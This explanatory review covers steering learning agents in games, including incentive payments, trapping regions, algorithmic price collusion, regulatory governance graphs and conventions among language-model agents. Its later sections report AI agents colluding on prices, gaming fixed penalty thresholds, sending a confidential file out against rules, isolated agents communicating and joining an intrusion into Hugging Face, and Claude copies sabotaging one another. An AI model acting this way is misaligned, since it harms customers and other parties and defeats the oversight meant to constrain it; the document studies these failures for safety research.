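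A larger bonus discourages departures from the target but adds to the designer's payments. If average regret is r and the bonus is b, a player departs in at most a share r/b of rounds. The designer pays the bonus in almost every round and compensation only after departures, so the average payment is roughly b + r/b for a small group. The average payment is smallest when b is about √r. If r falls like T^(−1/2), the bonus, the average payment and the share of rounds with departures all fall like T^(−1/4).

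The designer needs to know the game, the target and a limit on the players' regret, but not how the players learn. The designer also has to observe what the players do. In a game with several stages, it matters whether the designer sees each player's full plan, including choices for situations that never arose, or only the moves actually made.

| What the designer knows and sees | Limit on average payments and distance from the target | Extra rounds needed to halve the limit |
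|---|---|---|
| Target known, full plans visible | T^(−1/4) | 16 times as many |
| Target known, only actual moves visible | T^(−1/8) | 256 times as many |
| Target computed during play, full plans visible | T^(−1/6) | 64 times as many |

In a game where all players move once, at the same time, their moves reveal their full plans, so the faster rates apply. The limits are for the worst case, and the method did much better in experiments. When Zhang and colleagues used a standard poker-playing algorithm for the players, payments under a small fixed cap steered the players to the exact target in a finite number of rounds in most of the games.

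### When payments fail

Zhang and colleagues also prove that no fixed total budget, however large, is enough to steer the players. The players might choose the worse equilibrium whenever it is still an equilibrium under the current payments, and otherwise do something that costs the designer money. They could do this with low regret until the budget ran out, then stay at the worse equilibrium. The average payment can shrink to zero, but the designer must be able to keep paying.

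A fixed cap on each payment can also fail if the designer sees only actual moves. Zhang and colleagues' counterexample is a stag hunt with many players. Each player sometimes hunts alone and sometimes takes part in a joint hunt that ends as soon as anyone chooses hare. Paying for stag in the solo hunts would cost money even after everyone complied. To avoid that cost, the designer can pay only a player who chose stag just before another player chose hare. As the group grows, each player is in that position less often, so the payment has to grow too. For any cap, some group is too large to steer to its best equilibrium. Without a cap, the designer can steer the players at the slower rate in the table.

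Payments alone may also fail to hold players at a mixed equilibrium, as the earlier result about strict equilibria suggests. The designer can then add private advice to each player about what to do, much as a traffic light guides drivers at a crossing. The advice may be random, but a player who follows it doesn't have to randomise, so the designer can steer players towards following it. Zhang and colleagues show that a designer can use advice and payments together to steer players to any mixed Nash equilibrium, and to a much wider range of coordinated patterns.

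### Steering players whose learning rule is unknown

A designer who cannot wait for thousands of rounds might try to predict how the players will respond. Canyakmaz, Sakos and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes*, first vary the incentives slightly at random and record a few changes in behaviour. They then fit equations to the data, partly making up for the shortage of data by requiring that probabilities stay valid and that players move towards better payoffs. A controller uses the equations to plan incentives a short way ahead, applies the first step, observes the result and plans again.

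They tried this on a stag hunt in which a lone stag hunter earns 1, so the tipping threshold is two thirds if both hunters start with the same chance of choosing stag. The two players started with 40 and 30 per cent chances of choosing stag, which would normally lead both to choose hare. With only four observations and incentives of at most 2, the controller brought both players to stag after about eight units of time. Over 100 starting points, it nearly always brought the players very close to the target, while two other ways of fitting the equations left them far away on average.

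The controller did less well at holding players at the mixed equilibrium of matching pennies. Across 100 starting points, the players' final probabilities of choosing heads differed from one half by about ten percentage points on average. Canyakmaz and colleagues leave open which conditions would guarantee stability and whether the method works with many agents. The method also assumes that players follow a fixed rule, whereas no-regret learners can change theirs.

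### Steering by playing

Sometimes nobody has authority to change the payoffs, but one participant understands how the others learn. In *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games*, Zhang, Du and Dong (2026) ask where this participant, the controller, can lead the others.

The controller can move a single learner from any mix of actions to any other, provided both mixes use every action, if and only if two conditions hold. First, the controller must have a mix that uses all of its own actions and makes the learner indifferent among all of the learner's. Second, the controller must be able to change the learner's relative payoffs in every direction by varying its own behaviour. When the learner has two actions, the second condition means that the controller can affect which one is better.

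In the stag hunt, a learner is indifferent when its partner hunts stag three quarters of the time. It moves toward stag if the partner hunts stag more often and toward hare if less often. Suppose the learner follows the replicator dynamic and starts by hunting stag 5 per cent of the time. If the partner acts as a controller and always hunts stag, the learner passes 75 per cent after 4 units of time. By then the controller has earned about 6.8 less than it would have by hunting hare, but it breaks even at about 12 units. A patient partner can therefore steer the learner toward stag without any outside money.

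The controller can't do this in the prisoner's dilemma, because defection always earns the learner more than cooperation. No mix of the controller's actions makes the learner indifferent between the two, so the controller can only change how quickly the learner drifts towards defection. To prevent that drift, a designer would have to change the payoffs.

With several learners, Zhang, Du and Dong give only sufficient conditions. One requires that a single mix makes all the learners indifferent at once, and that combinations of the controller's moves can push the group in every direction. Some directions may be reachable only by alternating between moves, just as a driver moves sideways into a parking space by alternating between forward and reverse. The controller needn't have good intentions. Zhang, Du and Dong mention traders who might steer rivals' algorithms for profit.

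| | Payments to no-regret learners | Control with an unknown rule | Steering by a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Payoffs | Payoffs | One player's behaviour |
| What the designer or controller must know | The game, the target and a limit on regret | The game, the target and a few observations | The game and the learning rule |
| What the players may do | Anything with low regret | Follow one smooth rule | Follow the regularized leader |
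| Evidence | Proof, with rates | Experiments, and a proof that the equations can fit over a limited time | Proof, exact for one learner |

### Keeping play inside a safe region

If play cannot settle, it may be enough to know that it will never become dangerous. *Safe Multi-agent Learning via Trapping Regions* (Czechowski and Oliehoek) gives the example of traffic lights that learn how to divide green time. The lights can keep adjusting forever, provided every direction always gets at least a few seconds of green.

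A trapping region is a closed, bounded set of joint behaviour. Every learning step from a point in the set leads to a point strictly inside it, so play that starts there never leaves. If the steps are small enough, a designer only has to check the boundary, because play would have to cross it to escape. If the region is defined by a minimum and maximum for each variable, every variable must rise at its minimum and fall at its maximum, whatever values the others take within their own limits.

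In matching pennies, let x and y be the two players' chances of heads, and suppose the players experiment a little, which adds 0.1 × (1 − 2x) to the rate of change of x and a matching term to that of y. If both chances start between 5 and 95 per cent, they stay there, so this range is a trapping region. When x is 0.95, learning pushes it up fastest if y is also 0.95, at a rate of 0.95 × 0.05 × 1.8 = 0.0855. Experimentation pushes it down at 0.09, so x falls. On the other three sides of the region, the chances are pushed back inside in the same way. The same check fails for limits of 10 and 90 per cent.

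A Lyapunov function would prove more than a trapping region does, but the usual kind exists only if play converges. Czechowski and Oliehoek give an example in which almost no starting point leads to equilibrium, yet trapping regions are easy to find. They also tested four learning traffic lights in a simulator and found a trapping region in which every direction got enough green time.

Their rigorous check requires the learning rule and a limit L on how sharply its direction can change from point to point. It tests the centre of each side of the region. If play there moves inward faster than L times half the side's diameter, play cannot escape through that side. Otherwise the computer cuts the side in two and tests each half. If the learning rule is available only through a simulator, the designer can test sample points instead. These samples prove that play stays inside only if a known L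 rules out an escape between them.

The certificate also covers only the rules and conditions the designer checked, so if one company updates its algorithm, someone has to repeat the check.

### What the computation requires as agents multiply

Suppose one number describes each agent's behaviour and, on each side of the region, a designer tests every combination of ten values for the other agents' numbers. Two agents require 40 tests, four require 8,000, and ten require 20 billion. Fixing the number of tests per side keeps the total manageable, but the gaps between tested points widen as agents are added.

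A general game is also hard to write down. If each agent has two actions, listing every payoff takes 10,240 numbers for ten agents and about 32 billion for 30. A designer who has to compute a target equilibrium from this list faces a huge task even before the players start learning.

Steering also gets more expensive as the number of players grows. If each of two players departs from the target in 1 per cent of rounds, each has to be compensated in about 1 per cent of rounds. If 100 players do so independently, at least one of the other 99 departs in 63 per cent of rounds, so nearly everyone is owed compensation in most rounds. To keep the cost low, the players would have to depart from the target far less often.

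A designer can reduce the number of tests by limiting how many agents affect each other. If 100 traffic lights each respond to four neighbours, the same grid requires 2 million tests, since each side depends on only four other numbers. The check is even simpler if payments make the target action best whatever others do. In the stag hunt with a payment of 4 to a lone stag hunter, stag is better by 1 whatever the partner chooses. For learners who follow the replicator dynamic, any region that sets only a positive minimum chance of hunting stag is therefore safe, and the designer can check each hunter separately.

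## Pricing algorithms that settle on high prices

Steering stag hunters to their best joint outcome leaves nobody else worse off, but the best joint outcome for competing sellers is a high price, which their customers pay. Sellers who agree on prices break the law in most countries, but learning algorithms can reach high prices without an agreement, and those prices can be stable. A designer acting for the customers has to make them unstable.

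### Why undercutting may not pay

Suppose two sellers offer the same product to 20 customers every round. Each can charge a high price, which earns €1 per sale, or a low price, which earns €0.60. Customers buy from the cheaper seller and split evenly if the prices match. Each seller earns €10 if both prices are high and €6 if both are low. A seller who undercuts alone earns €12, and the other earns nothing. In a single round this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both charge the low price.

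In a repeated game, each seller can respond to the last round. Suppose both charge the high price if their last prices matched, and the low price if they differed. A seller who undercuts earns 12, then 6 in the price war that follows, then 10 again. That makes 18 over the first two rounds, instead of 20 from keeping the high price, so undercutting is worthwhile only if the seller values the next round's profit at less than half of today's. The price war is negative feedback that restores the high price.

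### What the algorithms learned

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple algorithms discover such strategies by themselves. They used Q-learning, in which an algorithm keeps a table that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. After every round it updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

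Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight on the future. In the small example with δ = 0.95, the correct estimates are 200 for the high price and 198.2 for undercutting. An algorithm that ignored the future would compare 10 with 12 and undercut.

In the main experiment, two algorithms sold similar products, each choosing from 15 prices and seeing both prices from the previous round. They chose at random often at first and then less and less, and they could not communicate. To measure the outcome, Calvano and colleagues calculated:

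profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what sellers earn at the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and monopoly profit is what they earn if they maximise their joint profit. In the paper's main settings, these were about 0.22 and 0.34 per seller, so a seller earning 0.32 had a profit gain of about 0.85. The algorithms' profit gains typically ended up between 0.7 and 0.9.

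Because high profits alone don't prove that the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price for a round, then let both continue as usual. The rival cut its price too, and after a short price war both gradually returned to their old prices. The algorithm forced to cut its price usually lost more profit than it gained. Prices also stayed high when the sellers had different costs or faced different demand, and when there were more than two sellers.

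### Slow learning and identical algorithms

Each algorithm's table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries, and learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds. At one price change a day, 500,000 rounds would take almost 1,400 years. A firm could train its algorithm in a simulated market first, but the real rival might behave differently from the simulated one.

Some economists also doubt that the algorithms really collude. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices fell much closer to the competitive level when algorithms also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged. Prices might then be high because the algorithms failed to learn what undercutting would earn. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the algorithms in that study explored mechanically, whereas algorithms that explore at random do learn to collude. The forced price cuts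 support this reply, since a seller that had merely failed to explore would have no reason to punish a rival.

A study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues provides some evidence from a real market. The researchers used sudden changes in how stations set prices to identify those that had probably adopted pricing software. Margins rose only at stations with competitors nearby. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software, and the increase began about a year later. Slow learning by the algorithms would produce such a delay, although the researchers could not observe the algorithms directly.

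### Sellers that use language models

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes long training and the risk of exploitation by competitors as practical barriers for Q-learning. Language models can set prices sensibly without long training in a particular market, and Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that they can also collude. When GPT-4 agents set prices in a market like Calvano's, prices rose above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went.

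In 2024, Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern when language models chose quantities instead of prices. Two firms could each make two products, and each firm had lower costs for a different one. Without communicating, each firm came to specialise almost entirely in the product it could make more cheaply.

Most such experiments use identical or nearly identical agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) examines whether collusion survives when agents differ in model, instructions and information, as they do across real firms. A later version of the two-product experiment, which also tested a remedy, included pairs of different models. On a scale from 0 to 4 for dividing the market, mixed pairs averaged 3.2 and identical pairs averaged 3.0, so using different models did not prevent market division.

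### Changing which sellers a platform displays

An online marketplace can make undercutting more rewarding without proving that anyone colluded. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied rules that show sellers to more customers when they cut their prices.

The simplest such rule is to display only the cheapest seller, but this may not be enough. In the small example, the cheaper seller already gets every customer, yet sellers keep the price high because any cut starts a price war. Sellers can also take turns being cheapest. If each seller earns €0.99 per sale in alternate rounds, each averages €9.90 a round, and customers save one cent.

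A stronger rule rewards a seller for past price cuts. Suppose a seller who undercuts keeps the only display slot for as long as its price stays down, and the rival can take the slot only by going another €0.70 lower. The rival would have to sell at a loss to do that, so it can no longer punish the cut by matching it. Undercutting earns €12 in every round instead of €10. More patient sellers therefore have more reason to undercut under this rule, although their patience previously sustained the high price.

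Johnson and colleagues found that, in theory, steering rules can help customers greatly even if sellers are infinitely patient and want to collude, and that the platform needs little information to apply them. In their simulations with learning algorithms, however, large gains sometimes required rules that depended on past behaviour and treated sellers unequally. These rules stopped the algorithms from taking turns and sharing the profit. For steering to work, the platform must also want low prices, and customers may lose some choice when it displays fewer sellers.

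### A public governance graph

Where no platform controls what customers see, a regulator can penalise collusion directly. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Institutional AI*. They used the same two-product Cournot market as Lin and colleagues, in which firms choose quantities and the price falls as total output rises.

The rules are written as a governance graph, a public file that lists each status a firm can have, what moves a firm between them, and the consequences. A firm starts as active and can move to warned, fined and suspended. Fines rise from 35 to 75 and then 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm cannot produce for several rounds. Warnings and suspensions expire, and two rounds of improved behaviour earn a credit that reduces a fine.

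A program called the Oracle checks public market data against fixed thresholds. It looks for firms that change output in the same direction at the same time, firms whose outputs stay unusually similar, products dominated by one firm, and firms that specialise in one product. If it finds enough evidence, it opens a case. Another program, the Controller, then applies a penalty only if the graph allows it, and records the penalty in a log that nobody can alter. Neither program changes what the firms decide to produce.

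To deter firms from breaking the rule, the chance of a fine times its size must at least equal the gain from breaking it, as with fines on a village pasture. With the market's published costs and demand, each firm earns about 1,444 a round at the Nash equilibrium and 1,800 if the firms divide the products completely. A fine of 35 per cent of the 1,800 deters division if the chance of being fined is at least 56 per cent, and a fine of 75 per cent does so if the chance is at least 26 per cent.

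The experiment compared the graph with two alternatives, having no rules and having a written ban on collusion in the models' instructions. Each of the three conditions had 90 runs, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in identical and mixed pairs.

| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for market division, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
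| Runs with strong or severe division | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe division | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The graph lowered the score for all six pairings. The written ban had little effect on average, and GPT-5 Mini pairs divided the market more with it than without it. Even with the graph, firms received penalties, including 427 fines, in 81 of the 90 runs, so the threat alone rarely prevented violations. The comparison involves more than enforcement, because firms under the graph also received a notice each round about their status and were told to diversify.

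### What the penalties measured

The Oracle's tests for specialisation and for dominance by one firm use the same measures as the score. Firms could therefore improve their score by avoiding the Oracle's penalties, whether or not their customers paid less. The next table applies the published costs, demand and scoring rules to four patterns of production.

| Each firm's output of its cheaper and its other product | Price | Profit per firm | Score |
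|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7 and 26.7 (Nash equilibrium) | 63.3 | 1,444 | None |
| 60 and 0 (complete division) | 70.0 | 1,800 | Severe |
| 80 and 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 | Severe |
| 33 and 22 | 72.5 | 1,568 | None |

Lin and colleagues often saw outputs of about 80 and 5. That counts as severe collusion, yet customers pay less than at the Nash equilibrium. In the last row, both firms make less of everything and customers pay the highest price in the table, but the score shows no evidence of collusion. The Oracle's check for similar outputs might also miss this pattern, since the firms still make different amounts.

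Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds. A regulator could monitor prices instead, but would need to know costs and demand to judge whether a price was too high.

### Should stability come from rules or from dispositions?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that safety should depend on enforceable consequences, so that even selfish agents comply. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) also argue for designing institutions, because agents can each do exactly what their designers specified and still cause harm together, as pricing algorithms do.

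Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, reply that rules always leave gaps. A contract can respond only to what someone can observe and verify. If no one can verify the difference between two situations, the contract must treat them alike, even when they call for different actions. Huang and colleagues prove that some welfare is then lost under any available rule, but they assume that under every such rule there are some situations in which no best joint outcome is an equilibrium. The loss follows almost immediately from that assumption, so the importance of the result depends on how often it holds. The assumption fails, for example, if a contract can cover everything that matters or offer unlimited payments for the right outcome.

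Their alternative is to build prosocial agents, which maximise their own payoff plus λ times everyone's total payoff. In one experiment, pairs of language models played a prisoner's dilemma in which they also chose how much effort to put in. An enforced contract could require cooperation but could not detect low effort. The table shows average scores for five models, where 100 means they always reached the best joint outcome.

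| | Told to be selfish | No added instruction | Told to be prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0 | 9 | 99.5 |
| Unenforced agreement | 10 | 89 | 100 |
| Enforced contract | 39 | 87 | 99.9 |

Under the enforced contract, the selfish agents cooperated 82 per cent of the time but often made little effort. Prosocial agents did almost perfectly without a contract. But models with no added instruction also did well once they had an agreement, even an unenforced one. These results are strong evidence that contracts cannot fully control determinedly selfish agents, but weaker evidence that ordinary models need a prosocial instruction.

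In a shared fishery, the selfish agents still tried to exceed enforced catch limits in 28 per cent of rounds. The agents also wrote some of their own limits too cautiously. They renegotiated in only 12 per cent of the rounds in which a contract was clearly inefficient, so a poor rule can persist even when the agents could change it.

### Rules and agents that find gaps

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested rules in situations where an agent could gain by breaking them. An agent had to pass a confidential file to a specialist. A rule prohibited sending it to an outside organisation without permission, but in most cases the outside specialist offered a higher payoff than the internal one.

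Agents sent the file out improperly in 46 of 384 runs when they had no rule, but never tried to when they had a detailed written one. A program that checked the file's current label allowed 22 violations, all in cases where an ordinary change to the file could make the label permissive. A program that checked the original permission instead blocked every violation. Agents attempted violations in 51 runs under that program, and in 44 of those runs they went on to finish the task properly.

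The written rule may have worked here and failed in the Cournot market because here it required one clear action, asking for permission, and agents that complied could still earn 9 instead of 10. In the Cournot market, a firm told both to maximise profit and to avoid dividing the market has to judge how much specialisation is too much.

Designers also cannot list every gap in advance. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) cites a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate. About 700 of them took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face.

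Penalties may also become ineffective if an operator can replace a suspended agent with a copy. Törnberg recommends holding identifiable people or organisations accountable. A rule can also make the copy inherit the original's obligations. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney, 2026) demonstrates this and several other arrangements in a simulation.

### Dispositions under competition

Whether prosocial agents help customers depends on whose welfare they count. In the pricing example, if a seller counts only the two sellers' profits, the high price is worth 10 + 20λ and undercutting is worth 12 + 12λ. Any λ above ¼ makes the seller keep the high price even without the threat of a price war, so sellers that care about each other can form a more stable cartel than selfish ones. If the seller counts customers equally, each euro it gains from them is a euro they lose, so λ has no effect and undercutting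 is better in a single round.

Competition can eliminate cooperation even when the cooperation harms nobody. Suppose firms choose agents for joint projects with the same payoffs as the pricing game. Two prosocial agents earn 10 each, and two selfish agents earn 6 each. When a selfish agent meets a prosocial one, the selfish agent earns 12 and the prosocial agent earns nothing. If agents meet at random and a share x are prosocial, a prosocial agent earns 10x on average and a selfish one earns 6 + 6x. The selfish agent earns more whatever the value of x, so firms that copy their most profitable rivals will abandon prosocial agents.

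Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can make a prosocial group collapse. Their agents were prosocial because of a line in their instructions, which a firm under pressure could delete. Without such a line, four of the five models behaved almost as if λ were zero in simple games. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* likewise reports that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas, with or without reasoning mode switched on.

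Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect one another's code and work only with those they can verify as prosocial. Suppose all prosocial agents and one in ten selfish agents pass this inspection, and agents that pass deal only with each other. Prosocial agents then earn more than selfish ones once they make up more than 15 per cent of the population. Below that threshold, too many of the agents that pass are selfish, and prosocial agents still earn less. Keeping good dispositions stable therefore requires an enforceable rule about who may take part and enough prosocial agents at the start.

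## Shared conventions among people and among language-model agents

In the driving game, a convention changes only if more than half the drivers switch together, because drivers who switch alone soon give up. But a much smaller group can overturn a convention if its members never switch back, because everyone else keeps meeting them. Such a group is called a committed minority, and the smallest share of the population it needs to succeed is called the critical mass.

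### How a committed minority overturns a convention

Researchers usually use the naming game to study shared conventions. Two randomly chosen members of a population each propose a name for the same thing, and both gain if the names match. Players can't see the whole population, so they have to guess what the next partner will say from what earlier partners said.

Suppose ordinary players remember their last five partners and choose whichever of two names most of them used. Everyone uses the old name until a committed minority arrives that always uses the new one. If the minority makes up 10 per cent of the population, the chance that at least three of a player's last five partners belonged to it is 0.9 per cent. The few ordinary players who switch hardly change what the others see, so the new name stays rare.

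If the minority makes up 20 per cent of the group, the chance that another member switches to its name is 5.8 per cent. Once everyone has met five new partners, the members who switched have raised that chance to 10 per cent. It then rises to 14 and 18 per cent, and eventually everyone uses the new name.

To find the critical mass, let c be the committed share and q the chance that a random partner uses the new name. Let P(q) be the chance that most of a player's remembered partners used it. In a steady state:

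q = c + (1 − c) × P(q)

When c is small, this equation has a stable solution with a low q, where the old name survives. At the critical mass, that solution disappears, leaving only q = 1. For players who remember three partners, P(q) = 3q² − 2q³, and the critical mass is exactly one ninth.

| Partners remembered | Critical mass |
|---|---|
| 1 | Any committed minority succeeds |
| 3 | 11 per cent |
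| 5 | 17 per cent |
| 11 | 24 per cent |
| No limit | 50 per cent |

### Experiments with people

In 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues tested this with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. Pairs of players saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned a small payment if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. After each group had settled on a name, the researchers added people who stuck to a different one and made up 15 to 35 per cent of the group.

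Committed minorities changed the convention when they made up about 25 per cent of the group or more, while smaller ones won few converts. In one case, a single extra person made the difference. Committed minorities could still succeed when the researchers doubled or tripled the payments. That makes sense if the payments reward any match, because larger payments give each player more reason to match but don't change which name is more likely to produce one.

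The critical mass can differ from 25 per cent. Centola's model predicted a higher one for people with longer memories, as the table shows. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) lists theoretical estimates from 10 to 40 per cent. Its estimates from real settings range from 0.3 per cent for some linguistic and political changes to between 30 and 40 per cent for the share of women in leadership. These estimates don't all measure the same thing, because people in real settings can also persuade, punish or leave.

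A minority below the critical mass may also succeed eventually if it moves around. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated people who copy the majority of their neighbours while agents committed to a new convention wander among them. In many of the settings they tried, the new convention always took over in the end, and the size of the minority affected only how long this took. Faster movement shortened that time the most.

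### Why groups keep harmful norms

James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler studied norms that had become harmful. In their 2021 laboratory experiment, players' preferences gradually shifted towards a new behaviour, but anyone who acted differently from the others paid a penalty.

Suppose the new behaviour is worth b more than the old one to each person, and people lose k whenever they meet someone who behaves differently. The benefit b works like the subsidy for keeping left, so the tipping threshold is (1 − b/k)/2. If k is twice b, a quarter of the group has to switch before the rest gain by following. If k is ten times b, 45 per cent have to switch.

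Andreoni and his co-authors found that a threshold model correctly predicted in 96 per cent of cases whether a group would abandon a harmful norm. Many groups kept the norm even when they could choose the penalty for not conforming, because they set it too high. Most groups did change when the researchers helped them reach a shared understanding of the benefits of changing. Players often wanted the change already, but each needed to know that enough others wanted it too.

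### Conventions that language models form

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the naming game with 24 agents, all using the same large language model. In each round, two random agents each chose a letter from a list of ten, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent's instructions included the results of its last five rounds but not the fact that it belonged to a larger population.

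The researchers tested three versions of Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Agents running each model settled on a single letter, and all but those running the oldest Llama did so within about 15 rounds per agent. Groups of 200 also agreed, at a similar speed.

Some letters became the convention much more often than others, even with models that had shown no preference between them in the first round. To find out why, the researchers reduced the choice to two letters. In one example, with M and Q, agents almost always kept a letter that had just produced a match and dropped one that had not. In the third round, agents chose M 85 per cent of the time after two particular failures, but chose Q only 45 per cent of the time after the same failures with the letters swapped. M therefore produced more matches, which led more agents to use it.

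A test of one agent with an empty memory would miss this collective bias. In principle, a tester could give a single agent every possible history, but the number of histories grows quickly with the number of rounds and letters. With two letters, each round has four possible outcomes, so five rounds allow 1,024 histories. With ten letters, each round has 100 possible outcomes, and five rounds allow 10 billion histories. The population also determines which of these histories occur. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) found that interaction can amplify individual agents' preferences, override them or create new ones.

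### Thresholds that depend on the convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents to populations that had already agreed on a letter. Overturning a letter that the model tended to favour took a larger committed minority than overturning the alternative, and the size of the difference varied widely between models.

In *Indirect tipping*, Flint and colleagues took eight words for emotions, labelled with Roman numerals, and measured the critical mass in both directions for every pair. The table shows results for large populations of one model, a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1.

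| Two competing words | Critical mass for one direction | Critical mass for the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| V and VI | 3% to replace VI with V | More than 63% to replace V with VI |
| I and V | 21% to replace V with I | 29% to replace I with V |
| II and VIII | VIII gives way to II without any committed agents | No committed group can replace II with VIII |

Word V therefore resists replacement by VI very strongly, but a minority of 21 per cent that prefers word I can replace it. A convention's stability depends on its rival, so a designer has to test it against each plausible one. Testing each of eight conventions against every other means finding 56 thresholds.

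Other models gave different results for the same words. In populations of a small Llama model, neither II nor VIII was stable against the other. Even the smallest minority broke up agreement on either word, but no minority could establish its own word, so the population never settled.

The critical mass also changed with population size. Results from small populations varied from run to run because the same agents kept meeting and chance events affected many memories at once. As the population grew, the critical mass rose for some pairs and fell for others before levelling off. A trial with 24 agents may therefore overstate or understate how well a convention will hold up among thousands.

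### Agreement among a thousand agents

Reports that about 1,000 language-model agents can agree without a leader appear to come from *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024). The agents in that study chose between two options with no reason to prefer either. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw the others' current choices and then made its own.

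Let m be the share that favours option A minus the share that favours B. For nearly all the models, the chance that an agent chose A was close to:

½ × (1 + tanh(βm))

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β is the majority force, which measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. Suppose 60 per cent favour A, so m = 0.2. With β = 3.75, the next agent chooses A with 82 per cent probability, so the majority tends to grow. With β = 0.5, the probability is 55 per cent, so the majority tends to shrink. The threshold is β = 1, because tanh(βm) is roughly βm near an even split.

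Full agreement takes a stronger majority force, because at any moment a few agents in a large group will choose the other option. With β = 2, a group of 1,000 settles at about 98 per cent on one side but almost never becomes unanimous. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that unanimity requires β to exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 3.5 for 1,000 agents.

The majority force fell as groups grew, so each model had a maximum group size, which was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the required force at 1,000 agents, the largest size examined. But the direct evidence at that size is thin, because only one run with 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents was timed.

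Later measurements differ on the effect of group size. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) put the limit for GPT-4 Turbo at about 1,600 agents, using the looser criterion β = 1. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested three newer models, including GPT-5 mini, in groups of 20 to 500 and found that the majority force stayed about the same or increased as the groups grew.

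Agreement is much less reliable in other tasks. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked agents to settle on a number when none had a preference. Groups often failed even without hostile members, mostly because they stalled or ran out of time, and larger groups failed more often. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), most groups of open models failed to agree on a colour unless every agent could communicate with the whole group. De Marzo's agents had an easier task because they chose between two options and could see a complete list of everyone's choices.

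### Why testing agents singly is not enough

The majority force can also hold a group at a choice that most of its members would reject alone. Suppose β = 2 and each agent's preference for the better option adds 0.5 to βm, where m measures support for that option. With no majority to follow, an agent chooses the better option 73 per cent of the time. But if a large group starts out agreed on the worse option, about 90 per cent of its members go on choosing it at any one time. Testing agents one at a time would reveal the 73 per cent preference but not this second stable state.

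*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) objects that developers build and test AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact. It describes three ways groups fail: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to work together; and collusion, where agents cooperate when they should compete, as the pricing algorithms did.

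Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that can cause these failures: private information, the structure of the network, selection for undesirable traits, feedback that destabilises behaviour, difficulty making trustworthy commitments, goals or abilities that arise only in the group, and new security weaknesses. Improving each agent can reduce some of these factors, but not all of them. For example, if two agents faithfully serve people with opposed interests, making them more faithful won't end the conflict.

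Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports several experiments with groups of its Claude models. In one, three copies of the same model each had to translate a shared program into a different programming language, and none knew at first about the others. They soon began to sabotage each other, for example by disabling accounts and repeatedly stopping each other's programs.

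Anthropic ran this test 120 times for each model. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. Nobody had told the agents to harm anyone, and the conflict could not have arisen if a single agent had been given the same task.

In another test, groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as job candidates, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had private facts that together favoured the better one. Over 400 trials per model, a single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of other models did so between 17 and 36 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected if a group had voted according to a single coin toss.

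Making agents more willing to believe a lone dissenter would help with this problem but could make them easier to deceive. Anthropic also tested how well an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time regardless of how often the scout lied, but the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent. People handle this trade-off partly through reputations and courts, which most groups of agents lack.

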